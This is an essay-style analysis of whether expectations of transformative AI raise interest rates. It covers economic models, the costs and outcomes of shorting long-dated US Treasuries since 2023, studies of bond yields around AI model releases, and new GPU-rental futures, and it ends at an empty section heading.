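New goods could also weaken the link between growth and interest rates. The formula assumes that a richer person has less use for an extra dollar. That may be true if growth means more cars and bigger houses, but if AI leads to a $500,000 treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a person's life, even people who are already rich might save eagerly. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a related difficulty, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could in theory cancel the whole effect of growth on rates. The same could happen if people cared only about having more than their neighbours, since growth that lifts everyone equally would leave them wanting money as much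 as before. Chow and colleagues answer that people's preferences aren't purely of this kind, and that extinction risk would raise rates in either case.

Anyone betting on higher rates could also lose money if demand for safe assets surges. Wealthy people tend to save a larger share of their income, so if AI makes them wealthier, they may put some of the gains into government bonds. That would raise bond prices and lower yields. Faster growth could also bring in more tax and make the US government less likely to default, so investors would accept a lower yield on its debt. In that case, the yield on a government bond might fall while the real rate on a risk-free loan rose.

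Companies' borrowing puts upward pressure on interest rates. Halperin gives the example of Meta, which issued a bond of about $27 billion as it built data centres. But *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, finds that lower investment in housing has so far offset the upward pressure from data centres. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that ageing, inequality and slower productivity growth have all increased the demand for assets since 1950, which tends to lower interest rates. An AI boom that made incomes more unequal would add to that demand, while faster productivity growth would presumably reduce it.

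### A race for a share of AI

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which rates rise even though people save far more than usual, which is almost the opposite of the 2026 model's conclusion.

The model begins with an economy that grows by 1.8% a year. At some unknown date, AI takes over all human work and productivity growth jumps to 30%. The wages that people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI workers. A parameter called λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of those workers depends on the capital it owns on that date. If λ is 0, every household gets an equal share. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much capital as another gets twice as many AI workers, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as many.

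Households therefore have a new reason to own capital, such as machines and buildings, before AI arrives. Besides its normal return, each unit of capital gives them a larger claim on AI's future output, which bonds do not. Nobody would lend money at the normal return on capital when they could buy capital and get the claim as well. Borrowers have to offer more, so the interest rate rises well above what capital earns in production.

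Maresca calculated first-year interest rates under two sets of AI timelines. One was based on Cotra's estimates. The other was based on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and put more weight on the next few years.

| λ | 1-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | 1-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 7.21% | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 12.22% | 16.34% | 12.47% |
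| 2 | 10.50% | 12.88% | 17.70% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 13.29% | 18.51% | 15.44% |

When λ is 0, saving can't get anyone a bigger share, and the model works like Chow and colleagues' model with the risk of extinction removed. Long-term rates rise because people expect growth, but one-year rates barely move because AI is unlikely to arrive in the first year. Once wealth affects people's shares, even the one-year rate more than triples. Most of the effect appears between λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the result doesn't require a winner-takes-all future.

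The race is pointless for the households as a group because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so after years of consuming less they end up with equal shares of AI workers. They save about 80% of the economy's output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme. Every household in the model also has the same timelines as people who follow AI closely, whereas most real households probably expect life to go on much as before. When the paper came out in February 2025, one-year US government bonds yielded a little over 4% before inflation, so there was little sign of such a race.

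The two Maresca models differ mainly in who buys bonds. In the 2025 model, the buyers are households that would rather own capital, so they want a high rate to hold bonds instead. In the 2026 model, the bond price can depend on people who expect to lose from AI and will accept a very low rate for safety. Much of the US government's debt belongs to central banks, pension funds and insurers, which often buy it for policy or regulatory reasons and may not respond to AI in either way.

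## Betting against long-dated government bonds

If the prospect of early AI raises interest rates, existing bonds will lose value, and those with the longest maturities will generally lose the most. A bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Duration is about 8 for a new ten-year US Treasury bond with a 4.5% coupon (the yearly interest payment) and about 16 for a 30-year one, so an investor who expects yields to jump usually shorts the 30-year bond. An investor who does this by borrowing and selling the bond must pay its coupons to the lender for as long as the bet lasts.

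### Ways to take the short side

The table gives the approximate yearly cost of each trade per $100 of bonds if yields stay where they were on 2 December 2026. On that date, the 30-year bond yielded 5.42% and overnight loans between banks cost 3.89%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The mortgage figure is from February.

| Trade | Yearly cost | Who can demand collateral | Gains from a rise in |
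|---|---|---|---|
| Selling bond futures | $1.50 | Clearing house, through the broker | Real rates or expected inflation |
| Paying the fixed rate in a swap | Usually a little less than futures | Clearing house or bank | Real rates or expected inflation |
| Shorting a bond fund | $5.40 plus a loan fee, less any interest on the cash | Broker | Real rates or expected inflation |
| Buying a fund that shorts bonds | $1.50 plus a fee of about $1 | Nobody | Real rates or expected inflation |
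| Buying put options on a bond fund | $2.10 | Nobody | Real rates or expected inflation |
| Shorting inflation-protected bonds | $3.30 plus actual inflation, less interest on the cash | Broker or bond lender | Real rates only |
| Taking out a fixed-rate mortgage | $2.30 | Nobody, if the borrower keeps paying | Real rates or expected inflation |

The price of a bond future already includes the carry, so the seller doesn't pay it separately. Someone who buys a $100 bond with money borrowed at 3.89% earns about $1.50 a year after interest, so a future for delivery in a year costs about $98.50. If yields don't change, the bond is still worth about $100 at delivery and the seller loses about $1.50. The seller deposits perhaps $5,000 for $100,000 of bonds, and the clearing house collects any losses every day.

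In an interest-rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on an agreed sum for up to 30 years and receives the overnight rate, which changes daily. Neither side hands over the sum itself. The fixed payer gains when rates rise, much like a short seller of bonds. Swaps are mostly for institutions.

An individual can borrow and sell shares in a fund of long Treasury bonds, such as TLT, but many brokers keep the interest on the sale proceeds. A put option on such a fund limits the loss to the premium. At an implied volatility of 15%, a two-year put with a strike 10% below the market costs about $4.20 per $100 of the fund. If yields rise by two percentage points, the fund falls to about $76 and the put pays $14. Like lc's calls, the put pays nothing if yields rise only after it expires.

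Some funds short bonds on their shareholders' behalf, and a few multiply the daily result by two or three. Because the multiple resets each day, these leveraged funds lose money if bond prices fluctuate but end where they began. If bonds rise by 2% one day and return to their old price the next, a triple short fund loses 6% and then gains 5.9%, which leaves it 0.5% down. At an annual bond volatility of 15%, the fund would lose about 13% over a year in which bond prices ended unchanged.

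Shorting the US government's inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, is the purest bet on rising real rates. If AI made goods cheaper, expected inflation could fall while real rates rose, and yields on ordinary government bonds might barely move. But the principal of TIPS rises with consumer prices, and the short seller owes the bond's lender this inflation adjustment as well as the coupon.

A 30-year TIPS issued in February 2026 shows how much the inflation adjustment can reduce a short seller's profit. It had a 2.375% coupon and sold at a real yield of 2.473%, or about $97.93 per $100 of face value. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) covers the August auction, by which time the price before inflation adjustment had dropped to $88.32. But the principal had grown by 3.055%, so buying the bond back cost $91.02. Someone who shorted it at issue would have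 made $6.91 before interest and coupons, compared with $9.61 without the inflation adjustment.

### How long can the seller wait?

For an ordinary bond with n years left, a yearly coupon of C dollars and a yield of y, the price per $100 is:

P = (C ÷ y) × [1 − (1 + y/2)^(−2n)] + 100 × (1 + y/2)^(−2n)

A 30-year bond with a 4.5% coupon, paid in six-monthly instalments, costs $100 when yields are 4.5%. If yields rise to 6.5%, the coupons are worth $59.07 and the final $100 payment is worth $14.68, so the bond's price falls by about 26% to $73.75.

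A seller who waits for this rise pays $4.50 a year and might earn 3% on the cash from the sale, so the carry is minus $1.50 a year. The bond also gets closer to maturity, which makes its price less sensitive to yields. After ten years, the same rise takes only $22 off the price. The next table shows the seller's profit per $100 if yields stay flat until the date shown and then jump by two points. Where the cash earns interest, the profit includes interest on the accumulated carry.

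| Bond and cash | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | Longest wait before a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% bond, cash earns 3% | $24.50 | $20.70 | $5.00 | 12 years |
| 4.5% bond, cash earns nothing | $21.50 | $11.80 | −$22.80 | 5.4 years |
| 5.42% bond, cash earns 3.89% | $22.20 | $18.40 | $2.40 | 11 years |
| 5.42% bond, cash earns nothing | $18.30 | $6.90 | −$33.50 | 4.2 years |

The last two rows use December 2026 yields. An institution can be more than a decade early without losing money, while an investor whose broker keeps the interest has about four years. With the 4.5% bond and cash at 3%, a yield rise of only one percentage point has to come within eight years for the bet to break even.

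As yields rise, each further increase adds less to the short seller's profit. At a yield of 10% the 4.5% bond is worth about $48, and at 30% it is worth $15. The short seller can gain at most $100 per $100 of bonds from the fall in price, so a bigger payoff requires leverage.

History is discouraging for short sellers who plan to wait indefinitely. The financial software firm Kamakura compared Treasury bonds held to maturity with six-month bills renewed over the same period. For maturities of ten years and over, the bonds had earned more from every starting date whose result was known by the end of 2022. For 30-year bonds, those dates are all before 1993, when yields were often very high. The 30-year yield averaged 13.45% in 1981, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A buyer at 5.42% has much less protection against rising rates, but the short seller still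 needs yields to rise before the carry uses up the gain.

### The trade proposed in January 2023

The best-known version of this trade comes from a January 2023 forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. They noted that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. For ordinary investors, they suggested shorting LTPZ, a fund of long-dated inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) with a duration of 20, or buying a fund that shorts ordinary Treasuries, such as TBF, TBT (with double the short exposure) or TTT (with triple).

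Chow and colleagues estimated that if real rates rose by three percentage points, roughly what their model implied for the Cotra timelines, LTPZ would fall by 60% and TTT would gain 162%. They multiplied the rise by the duration and, for TTT, by three. They also estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in Treasuries alone.

They presented these as rough numbers, and the 60% is too high. Duration shrinks as yields rise, so each further percentage point lowers a bond's price by less. A bond with a single payment in 20 years would fall by about 44% if its real yield went from 1.6% to 4.6%. TTT resets daily, so its return would depend on the path yields took as well as how far they rose.

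### What the short earned

Yields did rise, though by less than three points.

| US government bond | January 2023 | 2 December 2026 | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 3.42% | 5.07% | 1.65 |
| 10-year, inflation-protected | 1.22% | 2.91% | 1.69 |
| 30-year | 3.65% | 5.42% | 1.77 |
| 30-year, inflation-protected | 1.42% | 3.28% | 1.86 |

The ten-year starting figures come from Tipswatch's *New 10-year TIPS auctions with a real yield of 1.22%* (2023), which reports an auction held nine days after the post. The 30-year yield is for the day before the post and comes from MNI's market bulletin *back near friday highs*. The 30-year inflation-protected yield is the monthly average in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*.

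Suppose someone sold short $100 of new 30-year bonds at 3.65% and held the position until 2 December 2026. The bonds were then worth about $75, so the seller gained $25. The seller had paid about $14 in coupons but earned about $18 on the cash if it was in one-month Treasury bills. The bills yielded around 5.5% from August 2023 to August 2024 and still yielded 3.74% in March 2026, according to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 1-Month Constant Maturity*. The total profit was about $29 before fees, or about $11 if the broker kept the interest.

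A short position in 30-year TIPS did somewhat better, making about $35, including interest on the cash, assuming consumer prices rose 13% in total. The bonds' real value fell by almost a third, but the inflation adjustment offset part of that loss.

These are respectable returns on a trade that needs little money up front, though the S&P 500 rose by about 87% over the same period. The carry was also unusually favorable. Short-term rates were above the bond's coupon for years, so the seller of the ordinary bond earned money while holding the position, which would not be true of someone starting in December 2026.

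The profit also fluctuated. With interest on the cash, the seller was about $23 ahead in October 2023, when the 30-year yield was just over 5%. By 16 September 2024 the yield had fallen to 3.94%, according to Convextrade's *30Y Treasury Yield in 2024*, and the profit had shrunk to about $8. Anyone who had joined the trade at the 2023 peak had lost heavily by then.

### Was it AI?

Expected inflation can't explain the rise. The gap between ordinary and inflation-protected yields, a rough measure of the inflation investors expect, fell from 2.20% to 2.16% for ten-year bonds and from 2.23% to 2.14% for 30-year ones. The increase was in real yields, as the theory of early AI predicts, but several other things also raise real yields.

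Long-term yields also depend on the term premium, the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of renewing short ones. Larger government deficits can increase it because investors have to buy more bonds. The Federal Reserve's *The Treasury Tantrum of 2023* (2024) separates expected short-term rates from the term premium during the jump in yields between July and October 2023. Expected rates moved much like the two-year yield, which rose far less than the ten-year yield. The seller's first big profit therefore came mainly from a rise in the term premium.

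War and central-bank policy explain much of the rise in the 30-year yield in 2026. The yield was at its low for the year, 4.63%, on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began. It then climbed to 5.66% on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026). About 45% of the total rise since January 2023 came after the war started. Tipswatch attributes the rise to the inflation shock from the war and to heavier borrowing by government and companies. An inflation shock can raise real yields even if investors expect it to pass, because they expect the central bank to fight it with higher rates. In early December 2026 the two-year yield was almost a percentage point above the overnight rate, which suggests that investors expected several rate increases.

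AI investment played some part in the rise in long-term US government bond yields. When the 30-year yield passed 5.61% in September, The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) cited inflation worries and a large supply of corporate debt. Technology companies add to that supply when they borrow for data centres. A short seller of government bonds profits when this borrowing raises yields, whether or not transformative AI is close.

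The pattern across maturities doesn't settle the question, because early AI could raise either yield more. If investors saw an even chance of transformative AI within ten years and thought it would make later payments worthless, the ten-year real yield would rise more than the 30-year one. If they were sure that fast growth would begin in eight years, the 30-year yield would rise more, because the 30-year bond would span 22 years of fast growth and the ten-year bond only two. The ten-year real yield rose slightly less over the whole period. Since May 2026 it has risen more, from a monthly average of 2.04% in ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* to 2.91%, while the 30-year real yield went from 2.73% to 3.28%. A central bank about to raise rates would be enough to explain the ten-year yield's larger rise since May.

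The trade made money, but mostly for reasons its proposers had not argued for. Long-term real rates had already risen by two percentage points in 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The rise since then can't simply be attributed to AI either, and a short position opened in 2023 would have earned the same whether the investor was worried about government deficits or expected transformative AI.

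### Caps, panics and late recognition

A government that has to refinance trillions of dollars at much higher rates has a strong motive to cap yields, and its central bank can do so by promising to buy bonds at a fixed price. The Federal Reserve held long-term Treasury yields at or below 2.5% from 1942 to 1951. The Bank of Japan kept its ten-year yield near zero for years after 2016, and traders who bet against Japanese bonds lost so often that they called the trade the "widow-maker". Under a cap, short sellers keep paying carry while bond prices don't fall. If inflation then rises, real yields drop, and a short position in TIPS loses money as their prices rise.

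Panics are a more immediate danger, because frightened investors tend to buy Treasuries. Early in the pandemic, the 30-year yield fell to 1.27%, the lowest in multpl's *30 Year Treasury Rate*. A 30-year bond issued at 2.2%, about the yield in January 2020, would have gained roughly 23%. Short sellers of TIPS lost less, since the 30-year real yield fell by only about half a point between the January and April averages.

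AI itself could cause such a panic. A wave of layoffs, a serious cyberattack or a collapse in AI shares might send money into government bonds a year before investors concluded that growth was about to take off. Something milder happened in November 2026, when AI shares were falling. A new 30-year bond rose from $98.47 on 13 November to $102.13 on 25 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026). In those 12 days, a seller of $100,000 of bonds lost about $3,700, nearly three quarters of a $5,000 deposit. The Federal Reserve was preparing to raise short-term rates at the time, according to Tiarsmith's *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* (2026), so even a seller who had correctly predicted the Fed's plans would have lost money.

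The bet makes money only if enough other investors come to expect early transformative AI in time. A commenter under Chow and colleagues' post imagined that everyone open to the idea has already shorted bonds, while everyone else stays sceptical for years. Yields then stop rising, and the early sellers pay carry with nobody left to push bond prices down. Investors who foresee this may never short bonds at all. Another commenter doubted that trading firms would step in, because a firm like Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that might take several years. An employee who wanted to make the bet would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

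### Borrowing for 30 years

Borrowing at a fixed rate for decades is much like shorting bonds. Both the borrower and the short seller receive cash now, owe fixed payments later, and gain if interest rates rise. But unlike a short seller's debt, a mortgage isn't revalued every day. As long as the borrower makes the monthly payments, the lender can't ask for more money or change the terms if bond prices rise or the house loses value.

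In February 2026 the average US 30-year mortgage rate was 6.01%, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *New York Late Money Rates from The Wall Street Journal* (2026). A homeowner who borrowed $300,000 at that rate and put it in one-month Treasury bills at 3.72% would pay about $18,000 in interest in the first year and earn about $11,200, so the bet would cost about $6,800. If short-term rates later rose to 10%, the bills would earn $30,000 a year, leaving about $12,000 after mortgage interest. If the homeowner spent the $300,000 on a bigger house instead, the outcome would depend on house prices, which higher interest rates tend to lower.

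American borrowers can usually repay a mortgage early without a penalty. If rates fall, they can refinance at a lower rate, whereas a short seller of bonds loses money. Borrowers pay for this right through a higher mortgage rate. In countries such as Britain and Canada, most mortgages fix the rate for only a few years, which makes them nearly useless for betting against long-dated bonds.

A mortgage borrower also gains more slowly than a futures seller, who can take the profit on the day yields jump. The borrower collects it year by year, through the difference between what the savings earn and what the loan costs. The monthly payment on that $300,000 loan is about $1,800, and a programmer who loses a job to AI before rates rise still has to pay it and may lose the house. Keeping the borrowed money in bills reduces this danger, because that money could cover many years of payments.

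Institutions can borrow for even longer. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4%, so it will repay much less in real terms than it received. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists who expect early transformative AI should borrow cheaply and spend the money at once, for example on AI safety research. They called this "impatient philanthropy". In their example of a 50% chance of extinction within a year, borrowing makes sense at any real rate below 100%.

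## What bond yields did when new AI models came out

Andrews and Farboodi studied around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term US government bond yields fell around them, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields were still lower six weeks later, and short sellers lost money on these moves. If the prospect of early AI pushes interest rates up, yields should rise when a laboratory releases a surprisingly good model. Andrews called an earlier version of the result "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*.

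### Thirty release dates

An AI company's share price can rise just because investors expect it to sell more software. A Treasury bond pays the same however much OpenAI earns, so if Treasury yields move on AI news, investors have probably changed their expectations about something broader, such as economic growth, human survival or the government's finances.

Andrews and Farboodi chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots' answers. They counted only major updates to each laboratory's main series of models, from GPT-3.5 in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. This gave them 30 release dates, 16 of which are in 2025.

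For each release, the study measured yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after, and also tried 15 days on each side. The window starts before the release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its release. The yields are for bonds that make a single payment, with maturities of one to 30 years for ordinary Treasuries and two to 20 years for inflation-protected ones (TIPS).

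Many windows overlap. Monday 3 March 2025 was five trading days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two after GPT-4.5. A regression deals with this by treating the change in yield on any day as a sum of effects:

change in yield on day t = sum of α(t − release date) over all releases with day t in their window + other news

Here α(5) is the average effect five days after a release and α(2) is the average effect two days after, so both count towards 3 March. The total effect of a release is the sum of α over every day in the window.

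The paper first circulated in July 2025 as *Pricing Transformative AI*. The September 2025 version covered 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and used the median change in yields over the shorter window. It also found falls of more than 0.1 points for most bonds. Yields moved no further than usual around releases, but they fell unusually often. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves both up and down, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them.

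### Could it be chance?

With so few releases, other news could produce the same pattern by chance. To test how likely this is, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real release dates, and repeated the calculation for each set. The table shows the resulting p-values. A p-value of 0.04 means that about 4% of the random sets gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.

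The newer version also sorts the releases by how forecasts changed around the time of each one. On Metaculus, people predict when the first general AI system will arrive. The median predicted date moved closer for 17 releases ("faster") and further away for 13 ("slower").

| Maturity | All releases, 15 days each side | All releases, 30 days each side | Faster, 30 days | Slower, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
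| 1 year | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 5 years | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 10 years | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 20 years | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 30 years | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Yields fell mostly around releases of models that forecasters took as good news for AI progress, when someone shorting bonds would have hoped for them to rise. Around these releases, yields on ordinary Treasuries fell by similar amounts across maturities, while TIPS yields fell most at short maturities.

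Testing a dozen bonds will produce a few striking results by luck. After a correction for this, the p-value for all releases is 0.039 with the shorter window and 0.132 with the longer one. For the faster releases, the p-values are 0.007 and 0.040, respectively.

Another test keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for laboratories rushing out a model because a rival has just released one. The corrected p-values are weaker, at 0.080 and 0.150 for all releases and 0.030 and 0.120 for the faster ones, partly because the method has to drop every release after early July 2025. The size of the forecast change has a rank correlation of 0.59 with the change in the 20-year yield over the shorter window (1 would be a perfect match), but only 0.17 over the longer one. The evidence is fairly good for the weeks around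 a release and shaky beyond that.

There are also fewer than 30 independent cases. The longer window covers 61 trading days, and the 38 months of data contain about 800, enough for only 13 windows that don't overlap.

Andrews and Farboodi tried hard to rule out other news as the cause. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, and bank panics tend to push yields down. Yields still fall when any one, two or three release dates are left out, though the result is sometimes no longer statistically significant. The falls at longer maturities remain significant after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the mood of the news. They also remain significant when the random comparison dates come only from days with Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

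Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which is still a little odd because few bond traders could have tried the model by then. Rumours may account for some of the early fall, since information about GPT-5 trickled out for months.

### Open models had the opposite effect

All 30 releases were of closed models, which the developer runs on its own computers and sells access to. Anyone can download an open model, such as Meta's Llama, and run or modify it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 47 models released by August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The table shows the change in Treasury yields, relative to trend, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

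| Maturity | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 | −4.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | −19.8 | +11.6 | 31.4 |
| 10 years | −19.5 | +12.8 | 32.3 |
| 20 years | −17.7 | +12.3 | 30.0 |
| 30 years | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

The effect is close to zero when both kinds are pooled. The difference between the two kinds holds up well in further tests, but the rise after open models is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

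This makes it harder to attribute the falls to AI progress itself, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts shifted similarly around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields by how good the model was, how close it came to the best available, or whether forecasters moved their dates forwards or back. That last result fits poorly with Andrews and Farboodi's split, although the samples differ. Among closed models alone, Björkegren's estimates are in the same direction as theirs but very imprecise.

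Yields may have responded differently to open and closed models because investors care who will profit. A closed model may concentrate the gains in a few laboratories, while an open one lets thousands of companies build on it, and they may borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. The difference could also be a fluke. OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so their 31-day windows share 29 trading days. The regression can separate the effects of two such releases only by assuming that every open model has the same effect, every closed model has another, and the two effects add together.

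### Lower growth, or less chance of doom

If the falls were real responses to AI, investors may have come to expect slower growth in consumption (g) or less risk of extinction (x), either of which lowers real rates in the formula r = ρ + x + θ × g. The x term can also cover the chance of limitless wealth, which affects bonds in the same way as extinction.

Andrews and Farboodi estimate that the average release lowered real rates for loans starting ten or more years ahead by 0.098 percentage points. If θ is 2, investors cut their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points per release, or 1.47 points over all 30. That would be most of the roughly 2% growth that people normally expect in the United States, and the cut would have come during an AI boom. Such a cut is also hard to reconcile with technology companies' investment plans, which Wachter and Wachter take as a sign of high expected growth.

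The other reading is no easier to believe. Under it, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless wealth by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points in total. Their initial estimate must then have been at least 2.93% a year, which is about 59% over 30 years. Few bond traders in November 2022 can have thought that extinction or limitless wealth was more likely than not within 30 years, and even fewer can have abandoned that view because AI kept improving.

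Comparing an ordinary Treasury with a TIPS that matures on the same day gives a more direct test, because both become worthless if humanity dies out. If extinction became less likely and nothing else changed, both prices would rise by the same percentage. But ordinary Treasuries gained on TIPS at longer maturities, so a change in extinction risk can't be the whole explanation. The gap, which is only marginally significant, also suggests that investors came to expect slightly less long-run inflation.

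### Nervous savers and rich ones

Precautionary saving is another possible explanation. If a release made investors less certain about long-run growth, that uncertainty would build up over time, so rates for loans 20 years ahead would fall more than those for loans 11 years ahead. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

But their test concerns uncertainty about the economy as a whole, so it wouldn't detect saving by workers who fear for their wages, as in Maresca's 2026 model. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, from the asset manager PIMCO, gives a similar explanation. Farboodi finds it plausible that investors expect AI to displace workers and widen inequality, but says the data contain no specific evidence of this. The effect on yields in Maresca's model may also be too small to explain falls of this size, since the abstract on Marginal Revolution calls it "negative and muted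 for all maturities".

The economist Ricardo Caballero has proposed that the extra saving comes instead from wealthy people whom AI makes wealthier. If so, share prices should jump when an impressive model comes out, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually over most of the release window. This is evidence against the proposal, though not decisive, because much of the gain could have gone to owners of private companies such as OpenAI.

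### A safer government

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, gives the most optimistic explanation, that AI improves the government's finances. Tax revenue follows growth closely, while spending on pensions and health care depends more on the number of old people, so faster growth raises revenue more than spending. According to the Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the US government loses $572 billion of revenue and saves only $43 billion of mandatory spending.

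They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of yearly growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's $32 trillion debt, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. They put the resulting fall in yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another, so the size is uncertain. In their study of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over 15 days. If the 70-basis-point estimate is right, only about 0.013 points of extra yearly growth per release would produce that fall.

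I would expect such a change to affect the price of insurance against a US default, but Andrews and Farboodi report that this price hardly moved around the releases. Corporate bond yields also fell along with Treasury yields. If the government alone had become safer, the gap between the two should have widened around the faster releases, and it didn't. This doesn't refute the explanation, because companies may have come to look safer at the same time. Kung and Paron themselves acknowledge another weakness, which is that Congress could give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003.

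None of these explanations shows why yields didn't rise around the slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. But forecasters put that chance above 95% by autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

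### What it means for a short seller

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, which seems too strong. A slightly healthier budget or fear of layoffs could move yields by a tenth of a percentage point, and neither requires anyone to expect transformative AI. A change in yields over a few weeks also shows only a change in beliefs. Investors might have moved from a 1% chance of transformative AI to 2%, or from 40% to 41%.

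Small changes of this kind would be very hard to detect anyway. Under the simplified formula for a 30-year bond, a rise in the chance of transformative AI from 5% to 6% adds only about 3.5 basis points to the yield, which a little extra saving by worried workers could easily offset. A rise from 5% to 50% would add 2.1 percentage points, which would be much harder to offset.

For the same reason, the falls are weak evidence of what would happen if investors saw clear signs of explosive growth. Better government finances could remove the extra yield that investors demand for the risk of default or inflation, but they couldn't push yields below the rate on a perfectly safe loan, which might be rising sharply. Maresca's nervous workers are a more serious worry for the short seller, since they could keep even the safe rate low.

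From January 2023 to December 2026 the short position made money anyway, because yields rose for other reasons. PIMCO estimates that, excluding AI release days, yields would have risen by two percentage points over the period it studied. Borrowing by AI companies, unlike the releases, pushes yields up. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, expect data centres to keep needing large amounts of financing, much of which could add to the supply of long-term debt. Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) attributes part of that year's rise in yields to this borrowing. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) questions how much the borrowing raises yields, because investors have begun to treat AI companies' bonds as riskier and so less like Treasuries.

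Someone using futures to bet on rising yields could still lose a lot around releases. Björkegren estimates that the 30-year yield fell by 17.6 basis points around the release of a typical closed model. For a bond with a duration of 16, that raises the price by about 2.8%, so someone who had sold futures on $100,000 of bonds would lose $2,800, more than half of a $5,000 deposit. In February 2025, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a closed model within ten days.

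## Contracts on computing power and electricity

Bond yields also depend on wars, government budgets and central bank decisions, so someone who shorts bonds can be right about AI and still lose money. The price of renting an AI chip is much more closely tied to demand for AI. In August 2026 CME Group, which operates futures exchanges, announced two contracts that would let investors bet on that price. One tracks the hourly cost of renting Nvidia's H100, a chip many AI companies rely on, and the other that of its successor, the B200.

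### A month's rent on one chip

Each contract covers 730 hours on one chip, or about a month of continuous use, according to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). CME plans to list a contract for each of the next 36 months. The two sides settle in cash against an index published by Silicon Data, a company that collects rental prices.

*Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) gives mid-August rents of about $2.75 an hour for an H100 and $6.17 for a B200. A month's rent, at 730 hours, was therefore about $2,008 for the H100 and $4,504 for the B200. If someone buys an H100 future at $2.75 and the index ends at $3.50, they gain 730 × $0.75, or $547.50, less about $7 in fees. If they put down a deposit of $400, a fall of 55 cents wipes it out. Rents can move that far in weeks. The B200's fell by 13% between 20 July and 17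 August, which would have cost the buyer of one contract about $670.

The index covers only part of the market. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* says it tracks on-demand rents at "neoclouds", specialist firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, and leaves out the giant cloud companies. These rents react quickly to a shortage. But an AI developer with a three-year contract at Microsoft may pay a quite different price, and Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail to match a buyer's actual costs for this reason. The mismatch matters less to a speculator, who only needs the index to rise when demand for AI does.

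### The delay at the regulator

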